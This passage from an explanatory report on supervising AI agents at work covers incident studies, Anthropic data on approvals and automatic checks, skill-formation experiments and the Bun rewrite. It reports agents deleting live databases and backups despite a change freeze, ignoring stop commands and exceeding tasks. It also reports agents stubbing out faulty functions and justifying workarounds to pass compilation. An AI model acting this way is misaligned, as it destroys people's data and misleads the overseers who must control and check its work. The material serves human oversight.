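Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it off. If AI helps doctors find adenomas in three more patients per 100, switching it off for real patients one day in ten would mean missing adenomas in about three more patients per 1,000. Hospitals can avoid most of these misses by using recorded colonoscopies for most of the practice, which also lets an instructor show doctors what they missed.

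## Office and software work: supervising AI agents

AI agents are programs that work towards a goal by taking many steps on their own, such as opening files, running code and sending messages. A doctor performing a colonoscopy can see the same picture that the software analyses, but an office worker who gives a task to an agent may see very little until it reports, perhaps hours later, that it has finished. Anyone who can type a request can start an agent, but few employers teach people how to supervise one.

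### What the supervisor still has to do

Suppose a wholesaler's accounts clerk asks an agent to match 2,000 supplier invoices with delivery records. Before the agent starts, the clerk has to specify what counts as a match, what to do with doubtful cases, and when the job is finished. The clerk also has to set permissions for which files and accounts the agent can access and whether it can change them.

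The clerk has to judge when to interrupt the agent while it works, then check the result, which can take longer than the agent's own work. At a minute each, checking all 2,000 matches would take 33 hours. Checking a random 100 would take under two hours, but if the agent got 20 matches wrong, there would be a 36% chance that the sample contained none of them.

### How failures change as agents do more alone

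In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents in which an agent failed someone who used or encountered it. They took the incidents from two public databases, which draw largely on news reports, and sorted them into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. They coded autonomy as low in the 453 incidents where a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high in the 242 where the agent took the lead while people only delegated, approved or observed. Their definition of an agent is broad, so many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots and voice assistants.

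All 12 kinds of failure appeared at both levels, but in different forms:

| Failure | When a person is involved throughout | When the agent does more alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | A chatbot misleads someone about what it is | People can't tell whose authority its actions carry |
| Unclear source | One answer credits the wrong source | Material passes through many steps that nobody can trace |
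| Limited visibility | The user misses one action or setting | The user can't follow a long run of background work |
| Insufficient control | The agent ignores corrections in a conversation | It breaks limits set beforehand, or users can only switch it off entirely |
| Overstepping the task | One output goes beyond the request | It takes actions nobody asked for |
| Undetected error | A finished document contains a mistake | The mistake carries over into later steps |
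| No time to intervene | A false output reaches its audience at once | A series of actions ends before anyone can react |
| Failed intervention | The agent persists after an objection | It keeps acting after a stop command |
| No effective repair | A false statement comes back after a correction | Nobody can restore what it deleted or changed |
| Drift | Past conversations alter its responses | Its decisions gradually move away from the goal |
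| Outgrown permissions | It still reveals material after the owner withdraws access | It uses a person's authority for decisions that person never made |
| Dependency | People rely on it for emotional support | People stop supervising work they still answer for |

Some of the incidents would make good training material. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A company founder had explicitly ordered a freeze on changes, but Replit's coding agent still had access to the live database and deleted it. Supervisors have to learn to limit what an agent can do through its permissions, because it may not follow instructions.

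Operators should also practise stopping an agent before they have to do it for real. A director at Meta sent repeated stop commands from her phone to an agent that was deleting her email. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 messages.

A coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds, so faster reactions would not have helped. The agent used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but the token also gave power over live data. A supervisor trained to check permissions might have caught this, though the token's wider power was easy to miss. Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent, as well as on the model. The people who choose the settings therefore need training too.

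The study can't show how often any of these failures happens, because it has no count of the tasks that went well, journalists tend to report severe cases, and companies rarely publish mistakes they catch themselves. The search also missed some incidents. In a sample of 280 records it had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that about 230 more were in the databases. Agents with high autonomy were involved in 54 of the 60 cases where nobody had time to intervene, but this does not measure the risk of any particular agent. High-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the differences in the table may reflect newer products rather than greater autonomy.

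### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (the stretch of work after each user message), compared with 5% for new users.

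Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from in the loop to on the loop: they stop approving each step, monitor the work and intervene when needed. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent may have left long before their 750th session. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

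Approving every step can become a habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Approving nearly everything is reasonable if nearly every request is harmless, so Anthropic also ran a test in which it hired 1,053 people to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

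| Who caught the dangerous command | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and an automatic check | 137 |
| Only the automatic check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. Adding the testers to the check would have raised its catch rate by only about half a percentage point. The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

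Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check the default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The catch rates also don't show how often the check blocks harmless commands. Still, decades of research on vigilance would predict the decline during a session, and a course is unlikely to prevent it. Instructors could instead spend the time teaching people to review plans. People seem to examine plans more carefully, though some who reject one may simply have changed their minds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

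### What novices can do, and what they may not learn

Agents let people do work they could not do before. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to judge whether people achieved what they wanted. "Verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. So a lawyer may not need to be a programmer to create a program that finds missing clauses in contracts.

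Knowing the subject made more difference. People the model rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those it rated as intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests a moderate grounding in the subject may be enough. But the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look less expert.

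If an agent can't finish a job, somebody has to take over, and a supervisor who has always delegated may lack the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI can write their code. They recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

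The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010), according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs when an agent's program fails. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

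The way people used the assistant seemed to matter:

| How they used it | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
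| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so those who wanted to learn may have asked better questions. The experiment also measured only what people had learned in about half an hour. Shen and Tamkin did not test an agent, but they expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people using agents spend less time thinking about what to ask.

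Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who used it to explain concepts. The paper also describes a set of trials with 1,222 people in total, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

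An employer that wants staff to keep learning could therefore ask them to explain AI-written code before they submit it, and sometimes test them without AI. Someone would have to watch the test, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### The Bun rewrite

The most impressive results can depend on a supervisor who is already an expert. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and build JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the Zig programming language to Rust in 11 days, with up to about 64 agents working at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the agents.

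Much of the skill went into preparation. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the agent how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults. Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks on each of three operating systems. The tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could show whether the new version behaved like the old one.

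Sumner also had to notice when agents followed an instruction literally without doing the job. When told to get the code to compile, they began replacing faulty functions with placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Before accepting the final version, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

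In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other teams could repeat Bun's Rust rewrite if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a large budget. The rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. This is one project with no comparison, so it can't show how much of the success came from Sumner's skill and how much from the tests. Giving a less experienced engineer the same agents and tests would help separate the two.

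### When a machine can do the checking

Sumner did not have to read most of a million new lines of code because he could use tests, as the old program already defined what the new one should do. Automatic checks can replace much of a supervisor's skill if somebody can define the right result in advance and the checks do not depend on the agent's understanding of the task. If an agent misunderstands a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test and still be wrong.

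| Task | What a machine can check | What the supervisor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Move a program to another language | Whether it behaves as before in every test | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Build a new website | Whether pages load and forms work | Whether it does what users need and protects their data |
| Match invoices with deliveries | Whether amounts and order numbers agree | Whether the supplier and the delivery record are genuine |
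| Write a research report | Whether the cited documents exist | Whether they support the argument, and what is missing |

Some checks need little technical skill once someone has thought of them. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent from Lovable, a website-building service, wrote login code that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A customer who can't read code could have checked for this by trying to open a private page without logging in. A short list of such tests would be useful in any course for non-programmers who build software.

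The same study describes Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department. The report included academic references that AI had invented. Software could have found that the references did not exist, but someone who knew the subject would still have had to judge whether real references supported the conclusions.

Programmers' habits may be a poor guide for other offices. Software work accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public service for developers, and Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test. Checking work in law, medicine or finance can take as much expertise as doing it. An employer there that replaces experts with novices and agents may save money but have nobody able to check the work.

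### Briefing supervisors when the model keeps changing

A boundary-and-flaw record for an agent has to cope with models that change every few months, since an update can move errors as well as remove them. It helps to separate facts about the model, which expire quickly, from facts about how the employer has set up the agent. The wholesaler's briefing might look like this:

| Entry | Invoice agent (invented) |
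|---|---|
| Model and test date | Model 7, tested 2 November. Flaw entries expire when the model changes. |
| Task | Match invoices with deliveries. Not for approving new suppliers. |
| Access | Can read invoices and delivery records, and write to a draft list. Cannot make payments. |
| Flaw | Skips files that won't open, then reports the job as complete |
| Sign and action | The result has fewer rows than the invoice list. Find the missing invoices and match them by hand. |
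| Too little tested | Invoices in foreign currencies |
| How to stop it | End the job from the control panel. A message to the agent may not work. |
| Cannot be undone | Emails to suppliers. A person sends these. |

When the model changes, the wholesaler could rerun 30 old jobs whose correct results it knows. Even if the new model gets all 30 right, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the clerk still has to check its work. Entries about access and stopping stay valid longer, but somebody should retest them whenever the software around the model changes.

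The flaw in the table is hard to notice because the agent's report doesn't mention the obstacle. Asking the agent to list skipped files and assumptions helps, but that list may be incomplete too. Supervisors need evidence from sources other than the agent, such as row counts or the software's automatic log of every action. An instructor could have the agent run practice jobs on copies of the data, with a file removed from some copies, and ask trainees to find what, if anything, each report leaves out.

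### What employers teach

In July 2026, The Conference Board, a business research group, published a survey of nearly 1,300 workers. About 55% used generative AI or agents at least weekly, but only 33% had taken AI training from their employer in the previous six months, and 28% said their employer offered none. Most courses covered AI basics and prompt writing, and far fewer taught people to manage agents.

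Matt Rosenbaum, the survey's lead researcher, says in HCAMag's *Why your AI training plan might already be outdated* that many employers give ordinary staff only chatbots. A course on agents would not yet help those workers much. Rosenbaum also thinks that understanding the organisation's goal matters much more than a prompting method. This fits Anthropic's finding that people who know the subject get better results.

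Other surveys suggest that organisations are deploying agents faster than they are training workers to use them. KPMG reports that 54% of organisations are deploying agents and that 57% of leaders expect people to manage and direct them. HCAMag's *One-third of workers lack training on agentic AI* describes a survey in which 36% of workers said their employer had trained them to work with agents, but only 18% of human resources staff said their organisation had delivered formal training. The figures may differ because the two groups work for different employers or because workers counted informal help.

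These surveys measure attendance and opinion, so they can't show whether trained workers supervise agents better. Acorn's *The 2026 State of Learning for AI Fluency Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,200 professionals and found that most could not measure whether their organisations' investment in employee development had worked. Acorn sells training software, so it benefits if employers worry about this. But the finding is plausible, because a general course in AI literacy, which European law has encouraged, doesn't define what a good supervisor should be able to catch.

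An employer could test whether training helps staff supervise an AI agent by training a random half of them. Everyone would then review the same 40 jobs finished by the agent, ten of which contain serious errors. If the trained group does no better, the employer could replace lessons on prompting with practice on the agent's actual mistakes and repeat the test with new jobs.
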